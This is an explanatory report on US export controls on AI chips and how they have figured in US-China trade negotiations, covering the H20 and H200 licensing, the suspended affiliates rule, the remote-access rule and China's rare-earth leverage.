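# AI chip export controls in US-China negotiations: what each side wants and what has been traded

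## Which AI chip exports does the United States restrict, and who can change the rules?

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get government permission, called a licence, before they sell China the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) or the machines that make them. Rules that require a licence to send goods or technology abroad are called export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Their stated purpose is largely military. When BIS tightened the rules in October 2023, it said it aimed to further restrict China's access to technologies that could modernise China's armed forces (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

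Since 2025 the second Trump administration has eased, suspended or held back some of these controls while bargaining with Beijing over tariffs, Chinese purchases of US goods, and rare earths. Rare earths are metals, mostly refined in China, that are used in strong magnets and many electronic and military products. A trade truce in October 2025 suspended tariffs and export restrictions on both sides. It runs until 10 January 2027, and Donald Trump and Xi Jinping plan to meet on 14 and 15 December 2026. But most of the chip restrictions introduced since 2022 were still in force this autumn, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026).

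### What an AI chip does

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, and building or using one takes an enormous amount of multiplication and addition. The graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia and AMD sell for AI do thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. Training a model means adjusting its numbers until it performs well. This takes far more arithmetic than one GPU could finish in a useful time, so developers split the work among thousands of them. Large clusters of advanced chips are necessary to train the most advanced models, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of a January 2025 BIS rule. Running a finished model also uses chips for every request, so a country's stock of chips limits how many people can use its models at once.

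Chips that share a job must constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between them matters. Nvidia first tried to keep selling to China by slowing those links. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, traces the sequence. After BIS controlled Nvidia's A100 and H100 in October 2022, Nvidia offered China the A800, whose links to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, and the similar H800, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its language model. In 2023 BIS changed the test to a chip's total processing performance (roughly, its speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles) and how densely that performance is packed, which restricted both chips. Nvidia then introduced the H20, which is weaker in raw computing but good at running models. The US government blocked the H20 in 2025 and licensed it later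 that year. The H200 is more capable than the H20, and the Blackwell generation is more capable still.

### The layers of control

A ban on finished chips alone would leave China free to make its own or use someone else's, so BIS has extended its controls beyond the chips themselves.

| Layer | Main dates | How it restricts China |
|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | October 2022; tightened October 2023; partly eased January 2026 | Sellers need a licence to send China any chip above set performance limits. |
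| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | December 2024 | Sellers need a licence to supply the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. |
| Chipmaking machines | October 2022; widened October 2023 and December 2024 | Chinese factories cannot freely buy the tools for making advanced chips. |
| Listed companies | Huawei and others before 2022; 140 additions in December 2024; 65 in March and September 2025 | Sellers need a licence, which BIS usually refuses, to supply organisations on the Entity List. |
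| Remote access | November 2026 | Chinese companies cannot freely rent large amounts of computing power from data centres abroad. |

The Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that face these extra restrictions, covers only the organisations it names, which makes it easy to get around. Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS never listed Honor, which resumed buying from US suppliers. ChangXin Memory Technologies, which leads China's effort to make HBM, was still unlisted in September 2025. That month, BIS tried to close part of the gap with the affiliates rule, which extends the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it then suspended the rule under the truce.

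Renting was a larger gap in the controls. Companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that the new threshold for a licence equals the computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

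### How a licence works

An exporter applies to BIS, stating what it wants to ship and to whom, and BIS decides together with other agencies. Much depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve. Some lawyers describe this policy as "effectively barring" exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application without presuming denial, but they can still refuse.

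The H200 moved from the first policy to the second in January 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that made the change, covers chips with total performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any US customer's order, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers. An independent US laboratory must test the chips before export. The buyer must screen its own customers to keep prohibited companies from using the chips remotely. BIS expected the change to add about 100 license applications a year.

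The H200 is still on the control list. BIS changed only how officials review license applications for it, which was enough to make sales to China possible. Licensing has long been this flexible. The first Trump administration put Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC on the Entity List, yet BIS reportedly approved more than $100 billion of exports to the two companies between November 2020 and April 2021. Its guidance restricted only some technologies for each company. The number of listed companies is therefore a poor measure of how much trade has stopped.

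### How US rules reach goods made abroad

Most of these goods come from factories outside the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but factories in Taiwan make them. South Korean companies make much of the world's HBM, and the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon.

US export controls cover a foreign-made product if it contains more than a minimal share of US parts or technology. Under the foreign direct product rule, they also cover goods that a foreign factory makes using US technology, software or equipment, even if the goods contain nothing American. The rule has a very broad reach because nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American tools. BIS applied it to Huawei in 2020, extended it to advanced computing in 2022 and widened it again in December 2024, when it also introduced the HBM controls that bind South Korean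 firms.

The rule lets the US government restrict exports from a factory in Taiwan, but the government can't see everything the factory does. Huawei had its Ascend AI chips made at TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, by using design firms as intermediaries. In November 2024, the US government ordered TSMC to stop sending China chips used in AI.

The United States has mostly negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan, and its December 2024 rule exempts countries that align their own controls with the American ones. The alignment is still incomplete. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that US toolmakers may not service advanced equipment in restricted Chinese factories, while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can. This difference matters a good deal because the machines need regular maintenance.

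### Who can change the rules

Almost all of these controls are based on the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in 2018 as part of that year's defence bill. The act gives the president authority over exports with both civilian and military uses, and BIS exercises that authority through regulations. The act also exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposal and wait for public comment, so the January 2026 rule could take effect on the day it was published.

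BIS can suspend a rule just as quickly. It put the affiliates rule on hold for a year with a short notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official gazette. Sometimes it stops enforcing a rule without publishing a notice. In May 2025 it told its enforcement officials to ignore the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports. The formal repeal came eighteen months later. BIS can also impose licence requirements by writing to individual companies, as it did in May 2025 for chip-design software sold to China. It lifted that requirement in July.

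The president can change the rules without writing a regulation himself. Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow H200 sales to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the matching rule on 13 January 2026, as described in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The White House can also push for tighter rules. BIS described its remote-access rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this wording as a sign of a split inside the government.

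There are legal limits, but it is not clear who would enforce them. Trump set a 25% charge on the H200, which the government collects as an import tariff when the Taiwanese-made chips pass through the United States for testing. The 2018 act forbids fees in connection with licence applications, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Congressional Research Service is unsure whether the arrangement complies with either. The companies paying the tariff have little reason to sue, because they could lose their licences if they won, so Congress is the practical check.

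Congress can write controls into law, and three bills that would do so are close to passing as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. ChinaTalk contrasts controls that can change "at the whim of an administration" with a law that no later president could undo alone. Repealing a law takes a vote in both chambers and either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto.

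This difference is close to decisive in bargaining. A president can promise Xi that BIS will suspend a regulation and deliver within days, with an end date that preserves the threat of restoring it. He cannot promise the repeal of a law, because Congress would have to vote for it. But BIS can withdraw a suspension as easily as it grants one, by issuing a notice, and Chinese negotiators presumably take that into account.

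### "No room to compromise or negotiate"

Although the controls could be traded, the Biden administration was unwilling to trade them. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told her Chinese counterpart, Wang Wentao, in Beijing on 28 August 2023 that "in matters of national security, there is no room to compromise or negotiate" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Delivers Remarks Ahead of Bilateral Meeting*). Chinese officials asked for fewer export controls and the withdrawal of an order restricting US investment, and Raimondo later said, "Of course, I said no" (Jamaica Observer, *US commerce secretary rejects Chinese appeal to ease export controls*, 2023). The two sides agreed only to exchange information about the controls. Raimondo repeated the position to Wang in January 2024 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Readout of Secretary Raimondo's Meeting with Minister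 of Commerce of China*, 2024).

The first Trump administration had been less strict. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned US companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. ZTE had broken US sanctions on Iran and North Korea, then misled officials about disciplining the staff involved. It depended on American components, so it stopped most of its operations. On 13 May Trump wrote on Twitter that he and Xi were working to get the company back into business, and added, "Commerce Department has been instructed to get it done!" (Fortune, 2018). The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE paid a $1 billion penalty and placed $400 million in escrow.

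Officials publicly disagreed about whether the relief for ZTE was connected to the trade talks then under way. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross denied any connection (Gillison, 2018, *US, China reach $1.4 bn ZTE deal*). Trump linked the relief to "the larger trade deal", according to Thomson Reuters, which adds that Beijing had made lifting the ban a crucial demand. White House trade adviser Peter Navarro called the relief a goodwill gesture to Xi (Lincoln Daily News, 2018). On balance, Ross's denial is hard to believe.

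The ZTE case is still an imperfect precedent. The ban punished one company for breaking the law, and a fine could plausibly settle that. The controls that began in 2022 restrict a technology because of what China might do with it, and no payment by a buyer or seller changes that risk. This is why some former US officials saw the 2025 chip approvals as a break with past practice. The Congressional Research Service records their objections.

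## Have chip controls been traded away so far?

Washington has traded some chip controls away, but probably not the ones that matter most to AI. Since spring 2025 it has given up the affiliates rule and a licence requirement on chip-design software in return for Chinese rare earths. BIS had introduced each only weeks earlier. The Trump administration has also allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips, and its officials have given different reasons for those decisions. For thirteen months BIS added no companies to the Entity List, reportedly to avoid angering Beijing. It kept its controls on HBM, chipmaking machines and Blackwell chips throughout, and in November 2026 it restricted the rental of computing power abroad.

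Washington may ease a chip control during trade talks for reasons unrelated to the talks. Nvidia lobbied hard to sell in China, and some US officials thought such sales served American interests regardless of what Beijing did. To judge whether a control was traded away, it helps to ask whether officials said the change was part of a deal, whether China gave something in return, and whether Washington would probably have made the change anyway. The last question matters most, but answering it always involves some guesswork.

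### What each side gave

In April 2025 Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods, China retaliated, and the rates on both sides soon passed 100%. China also began requiring licences to export several rare earths, which US manufacturers could not easily replace. The two governments began talks in Geneva in May and have kept meeting since.

| Meeting | What the United States gave | What China gave |
|---|---|---|
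| Geneva, May 2025 | Cut most of its new tariffs for 90 days | Cut its retaliatory tariffs for 90 days |
| London, June 2025 | Agreed to lift new restrictions on chip-design software and some other exports | Agreed to approve exports of rare earths |
| Busan, South Korea, 30 October 2025 | Suspended the affiliates rule and new port fees for a year; cut its fentanyl-related tariff from 20% to 10% | Suspended its October rare-earth controls and its port countermeasures for a year; agreed to buy soybeans |
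| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreed to joint boards on trade and investment | Agreed to the same boards; pledged to buy aircraft and farm goods, according to US officials |
| Washington, September 2026 | Extended the truce to 10 January 2027 | Extended the truce to the same date |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Announced no new concession | Announced no new concession |

The 2026 summits mostly produced arrangements for further talks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the Beijing and Washington meetings also produced a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods and an agreement to communicate better about AI risks. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they had divided the tariff cuts fairly, but the two governments had not finalised the cuts a week earlier, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The presidents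 also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an "action plan" for stable relations, but China's foreign ministry gave no details or timetable.

Even where the United States got something in return for a control, China has delivered only part of what it promised. In May Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, gave Beijing a passing grade on rare-earth licences but admitted they could be slow, according to ABC Color's *Greer dice que los semiconductores no se trataron durante la cumbre* (2026). By July he was telling senators that the United States was not getting enough critical minerals from China, according to Seth's *US not getting enough critical minerals from China, Greer warns Senate* (2026). In November China was on track to meet its soybean pledge for the year but had made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases. Its rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before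 the 2025 escalation, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

### Software and subsidiaries: the acknowledged exchanges

The first exchange came out of the London talks. In late May 2025 BIS had told chip-design software companies to get licences for their Chinese customers. On 27 June China's Commerce Ministry said that it would approve eligible exports of controlled goods and that the United States would correspondingly lift a series of restrictions. US Commerce Secretary Lutnick likewise said that Washington would remove its countermeasures once the rare earths arrived. BIS dropped the software requirement within a week of the ministry's statement. The requirement had lasted about five weeks, and it is hard to see why BIS would have withdrawn it so soon without the deal.

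Suspending the affiliates rule was a bigger concession because the rule reached far more companies. It added together the stakes of all listed owners. If one listed company held 30% of a firm and another held 20%, exports to that firm needed a licence too, under the strictest terms that applied to either owner. Exporters therefore had to check who owned a customer, not just whether it was listed. The National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that an exporter that could not establish who owned its customer might have to apply for a licence before selling.

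BIS issued the Affiliates Rule on 29 September 2025. China responded in October with broad controls on rare earths, and at Busan on 30 October each side agreed to suspend its measure for a year. China's Commerce Ministry published both suspensions in a single document, according to Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι*, which draws on the Financial Times. The White House announced the US suspension in a fact sheet on 1 November. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, Washington suspended the rule "in exchange for" Beijing's suspension (*BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026)).

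A few days before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the US negotiating team, said that US export controls had not changed. This was literally true, since BIS had not yet suspended anything. But according to the Chinese ministry, negotiators had agreed on the Busan terms the previous weekend, and the two presidents then endorsed them. If that is right, the suspension was already part of the package, or very nearly, when Bessent spoke. Official denials in these talks can be accurate about the rules in force and still give the wrong impression of what is on offer.

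BIS almost certainly would not have suspended the rule otherwise. It had published the rule only six weeks before the suspension began, and it left the text unchanged so that it could bring the restrictions back.

How much the United States gave up is less clear. The suspension put US policy back where it was on 28 September, and China's suspension put Chinese policy back where it was in early October. Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described the Busan meeting as a de-escalation of steps that both sides had taken since Trump took office, according to Macao News' *Xi-Trump summit yields results in South Korea*. On that view, neither side lost anything it had held for long. But unlisted subsidiaries of listed companies can again buy many US goods that their parents cannot.

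The suspension of the affiliates rule was due to end on 9 November 2026. Bessent announced on 23 September that the truce would continue until 10 January, but he didn't say whether this covered the rule, and lawyers spent October telling exporters to prepare for its return. On 5 November, BIS issued a notice extending the suspension to 10 January 2027. The notice gave no substantive reason, according to Crowell & Moring. The United States has now made the same concession twice in exchange for the truce, and could do so again.

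### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped the sales. On 14 July Nvidia announced the government had promised to grant the licences. Lutnick said the next day that the administration had put the chip "in the trade deal with the magnets", meaning the rare-earth magnets China had agreed in London to supply. Bessent called the H20 a negotiating chip that the United States had used in Geneva and London. But in June he had told senators that there was no exchange of chips for rare earths.

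The July statements are fairly strong evidence that the reversal was linked to the magnets, because two cabinet members made them on the record. They are weaker evidence that the magnets caused the reversal, because China had promised the magnets five weeks earlier and the United States had already lifted other restrictions in return. Both men also had a reason to describe the decision as a bargain. Members of Congress were attacking it as a national security risk, and it was easier to defend if the United States was getting magnets for it.

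There was also a case for the sales unrelated to magnets. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued for months that the ban was handing the Chinese market to Huawei, and he met Trump a few days before the announcement. The Trump administration had imposed the ban only in April, so reversing it restored a policy that even the Biden administration had accepted. The talks probably made the reversal easier, and perhaps quicker, but Nvidia would quite likely have got its licences eventually without them.

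The H200 approval looks even less like an exchange. When Trump announced it on 8 December 2025, he said he had informed Xi and that Xi had responded positively, but he named no Chinese concession. The reasons given by the Bureau of Industry and Security and by Greer don't depend on anything China did either. In its January rule, the bureau described the change as necessary to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. Greer later said the decision had balanced national security against the benefits of overseas markets, according to The Standard.

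The rule's conditions also suggest that officials had aims other than pleasing Beijing. Besides meeting the performance limits and the cap on volume, a chip had to be on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. This appears to rule out new Nvidia chips designed to fall just under the limits, as the H800 and H20 were. The more lenient review applies only to shipments from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial, as does a seller shipping from a third country. Exporters must also certify that making the chips will not reduce the factory capacity available to US customers, and name any remote users from a list of countries that includes China, Russia and Iran. The testing requirement is lighter than it first appears, since the laboratory may check a sample from each batch.

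Licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. None of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May. The Korea Times reported in September that Beijing had later let a few companies buy capped quantities. Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China.

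The simplest explanation for the H200 approval is that Nvidia persuaded Trump, after months of lobbying, that the sales were good business. If Xi had bargained for the chips, it would be odd for his government to then block most purchases. Beijing may have wanted the principle of access more than the chips, or Trump may have meant the approval as a goodwill gesture after Busan. Dan Wang, the China director at the consultancy Eurasia Group, counts the easing of US technology restrictions among China's gains from the summits, but that does not show that China gave anything in return.

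### The companies that BIS did not list

Trade talks also affected decisions that BIS never announced. In March 2025, before the Geneva meeting, BIS added dozens of organisations, most of them Chinese, to the Entity List at once. They included the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and six subsidiaries of the cloud computing company Inspur, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. After October 2025, BIS stopped making such additions for more than a year.

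Reuters explained part of the reason in a June 2026 report, which The Straits Times ran as *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026). A committee of officials from several departments had approved more than 100 companies for the list in 2025, including DeepSeek and the memory maker ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), but the Commerce Department had not published their names. One source said at least 75 of the Chinese companies worked on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. Others had supplied parts for Russian drones that came down in Poland, or sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities.

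Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions, according to people familiar with the matter. BIS did not directly answer questions about the delay but said it used many tools against "bad actors" every day. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said the pause was the longest in more than a decade.

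This is the reverse of the H20 case. No official has said on the record that the pause was part of a deal, and China gave nothing specific for it. But the evidence of what would have happened without the pause is unusually good, because the committee had already approved the companies for listing. Officials were also worried about listings disrupting talks before the Busan truce. SGGP's *Chính quyền Mỹ lên kế hoạch đưa nhiều hãng sản xuất chip* reported in May 2025 that BIS had drafted a list that included CXMT and subsidiaries of the chipmaker SMIC, and that some officials argued that publishing it so soon after Geneva could damage the talks.

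BIS was slow at almost everything in this period, including replacing the AI Diffusion Rule, and critics saw the lack of listings as part of a wider inability to act. This rival explanation could account for a delay of weeks or months, but it does not easily explain why officials left more than 100 approved names unpublished. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, concluded that trade policy was "overshadowing" national security, which is probably right on the available evidence.

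The terms that China's Commerce Ministry published after Busan include a consensus on handling individual cases involving companies, but that phrase is too vague to show whether Washington promised to hold back. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told The Korea Times that Chinese officials regard any new control as a violation of the Busan agreement. If he is right, Beijing believes the deal requires Washington to refrain from new controls as well as suspend one rule. When the Reuters report appeared, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman criticised the Entity List in general. An article in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, said that the delay would be "a positive signal" if the report was true (Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026)).

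The pause ended on 23 November 2026, when BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities had been investigating since 2024 over whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China. BIS also listed six companies linked to Megaspeed from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). One of them was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which called the listing erroneous and said it would contest it (*US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). But all seven companies were in Southeast Asia, and DeepSeek and CXMT were still off the list, so the restraint continues for those two.

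### What Washington kept and tightened

The most important controls have not changed. The December 2024 package on HBM and chipmaking machines stayed in place through every round of talks. It added eight categories to the BIS control list and revised eight others, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

China retaliated for that package within a day by largely banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips, optical equipment and ammunition. It suspended the ban after Busan and has now extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to UA.News' *China extends US export restriction suspension until January 27* (2026). Beijing has set aside its retaliation while the controls that provoked it remain, so it is hard to argue that the United States has simply been giving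 ground. However, China can still bring the ban back.

Trump has so far kept Blackwell chips out of the bargaining, but his comments leave room for a change. After Busan, he said that he and Xi had discussed semiconductors, though not the most advanced chips, and that Nvidia would talk to China about exports. In November 2026, he suggested on Fox News that the United States could allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, once better chips had replaced them. The H200 was approved for sale to China in much the same way, after better chips had replaced it.

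The remote-access rule of 16 November 2026 is the clearest tightening of the period. Earlier rules controlled where a chip went and who bought it, and this one also controls who uses it. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 750 H100s. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent 500 H100s to its only Chinese customer without a licence, but not 1,000. It could not avoid the limit by splitting the work between two linked buildings, because BIS adds their capacity together.

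The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. If the Malaysian data centre starts renting above the threshold next year, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already providing such access have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence if they want to continue. An exporter also cannot protect itself by not asking about a data centre's customers. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information about them, BIS will presume that the exporter knows of a violation, according to WilmerHale.

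The rule also addresses smuggling and chips that Chinese companies design themselves. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the recipient belongs to a US company, in which case the supplier must file monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates. Chip factories must get a licence to hand over advanced chips made for designers that BIS has neither approved nor authorised. This should make it harder to repeat Huawei's use of intermediaries at TSMC.

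The rule does allow exceptions. BIS will review applications case by case, and data centres may provide unlimited computing power for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies, as long as the exporter or operator reports the arrangement. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for public comments, and the 90-day period for existing data centres ends in mid-February. Both dates fall after the truce expires, so Washington could still soften the rule as part of an extension of the truce.

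The rule may also be open to challenge in court. BIS used to advise that export regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also supported a bill that would have given it authority over such services, but Congress has not passed the bill.

The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, which suggests that Washington is not trading everything for calm. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that Beijing accused the United States of "economic coercion" and warned of countermeasures. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the latest curbs, sat beside Trump at the meeting, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

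But the rule followed weeks of pressure over the Megaspeed scandal and might well have come later without it. The summit also delayed some controls, even in the month when they tightened most. Trump put off tougher chip limits before the trip, according to US media reports cited by CNA. Asked about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, he told reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there."

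### Were chip controls "off the table"?

Greer has repeatedly said the United States is not negotiating over chip controls. In April 2026, Semafor asked him whether export controls would be on the table during Trump's visit to Beijing (*Greer*, 2026). He said no. The Chinese always raised them, he said, but they were national security decisions for the US government alone. After the May summit, he said the two sides "did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting". In September, he said his side had taken all the export controls "that are national security issues" off the table. He called the best US chips "the crown jewels of American technology" and said conversations about them were "not really happening in these negotiations" (The Korea Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Monday, says Greer*).

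For the summits themselves, the record mostly supports him. China's September list of eight results did not mention export controls, and its account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chips. Beijing would have had good reason to advertise a US concession on either. These omissions are not conclusive because, as Triolo points out, neither government wants to admit to progress that critics at home could call a concession. But no new relief on advanced chips followed any of the three meetings in 2026.

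Greer's claim is not true of export controls in general. On 23 September, two days before he said that national security controls were off the table, Bessent announced the extension of a truce that includes the suspension of the affiliates rule. That rule extends the Entity List, which BIS uses against companies it considers a threat to national security, and BIS has always treated the rule as a national security control. When Greer spoke in May, BIS was also holding back more than 100 approved listings.

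Greer has not always kept export controls separate from trade. On 17 May he told CBS that the new Board of Trade would deal with non-sensitive goods such as farm products, energy and aircraft. Moments later he listed tariffs, import controls and export controls among US measures on China, and said it was better for the two governments to discuss such things formally (CBS News' *Transcript* (2026)). Other US officials treat permission to export goods other than chips as a bargaining tool. China wants guarantees that it can keep buying American aircraft parts, but the US government has been reluctant to give them because it sees the parts as leverage for future concessions, according to sources in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aims to leverage US aircraft-part exports to China*.

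## How did rare earths bring chip controls into the talks?

The United States can bargain with aircraft parts, and China with rare earths and the magnets that contain them, which foreign carmakers and arms makers cannot easily buy elsewhere. When China slowed magnet exports in spring 2025, car plants began to halt production within about five weeks. Washington responded by restricting chip-design software, then soon lifted the restriction in exchange for rare earths. Since then, both governments have treated chip rules and minerals as tradable for each other.

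### How a missing licence stops a factory

Since April 2025 Chinese companies have needed a licence to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and magnets that contain them. The Chinese supplier applies to the Commerce Ministry, but its foreign customer has to document who will use the material and for what. Zhou (2026), in a briefing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, lists incomplete or inconsistent paperwork among the most common causes of delay. The review takes 45 days, according to China Briefing's *How Will China's Rare Earth Export Controls Impact Industries and Businesses?* (2025), and in 2025 exporters had to file again for every order.

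Chinese officials can therefore delay shipments without refusing anyone, and they can choose whose shipments to delay. A US congressional commission found that in 2025 magnets for Indian carmakers sat in Chinese ports while officials approved shipments to German and American carmakers, according to Business Standard's *China leveraging India's supply-chain dependence to curb its rise*. China's Commerce Ministry says it approves applications for legitimate civilian use, according to Global Times' *China's Jan-July rare-earth exports fall 10%* (2026).

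Rare earths make up less than 1% of a vehicle's value, according to the International Energy Agency's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026). But carmakers cannot finish a car without rare-earth magnets, which go into brakes, steering, seat motors and windscreen wipers. In June 2025 Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, called the company's supply "hand-to-mouth" in an interview reported by Fortune (2025).

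China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, but it refined 91% of them and made 94% of the magnets, according to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. Johnston (2026), in the US Geological Survey's *Rare Earths (Heavy)*, traced all direct US imports of terbium between 2021 and 2024 to China and recorded no government stockpile of heavy rare earths. Schnebele (2026), in the Survey's *Gallium*, put China's share of primary gallium at 99%. China has less leverage with antimony, since it mines only 36% of it.

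These are small markets. The United States imported about 100 tonnes of heavy rare-earth compounds and metals in 2025. China earned $584 million from exporting rare-earth ores, metals and compounds in the first ten months of 2026, according to The Tribune's *China's rare earth export value surges 46.4 pc to USD 584.3 million* (2026). That figure excludes magnets, but it suggests that Beijing gives up little revenue when it withholds the raw materials.

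### From gallium to magnets

China responded to the December 2024 chip rules by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It had already required licences for gallium exports since August 2023. The ban made gallium expensive but did not stop Americans from using it. Schnebele's figures show that US manufacturers used about 19 tonnes in 2025, slightly more than the year before, and that imports of gallium metal more than doubled. Hart and Funaiole (2026), in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, think much of it came from recycled chip-factory scrap. They found that the price outside China had more than tripled since the start of 2025, reaching a record $1,850 a kilogram in April 2026.

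China introduced the April 2025 licences in response to Trump's tariffs, not to chip controls, and they did damage much faster. CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access* reports that China had approved only about a quarter of applications by June. Suzuki suspended production of its Swift car, several European suppliers shut plants or production lines, and magnet shipments to Germany halved between March and April. Ford idled its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week in May. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, later said, "We shut down plants for three weeks", according to Ford Authority (2025). Argus Media's *Ford pauses production at Chicago plant* reports that Ford said at the time it had brought forward a planned week of downtime, so the lost output may have been smaller than Farley's statement suggests.

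Washington brought chips into this dispute by restricting design software while the licences were stalled. The exchange that followed gave Beijing good reason to think it could get other technology controls lifted in the same way.

In October, ten days after BIS issued the affiliates rule, China tried this on a much larger scale. It announced controls on five more rare earths and on goods that foreign companies make with Chinese material. Those goods were covered if the Chinese material made up at least 0.1% of their value, according to Project Blue's *China's Ministry of Commerce announces enhanced export controls on rare earths*. A German company could have needed Beijing's permission to ship a $10,000 machine to Texas if it contained $10 worth of Chinese rare-earth material.

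China's October rules borrowed heavily from American ones. They covered shipments between two foreign countries and by default denied licences to any company at least half owned by an organisation on China's own lists, according to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*. Companies developing logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, which include every current AI processor, would have faced case-by-case review, according to Thomson Reuters' *China expands export controls on rare earths, battery materials, and related technologies*.

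The IEA estimates that full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China at risk, nearly half of it in the car industry. The estimate is better read as a measure of exposure than as a forecast, since China would presumably have granted many of the licences.

### Which side's controls give more leverage?

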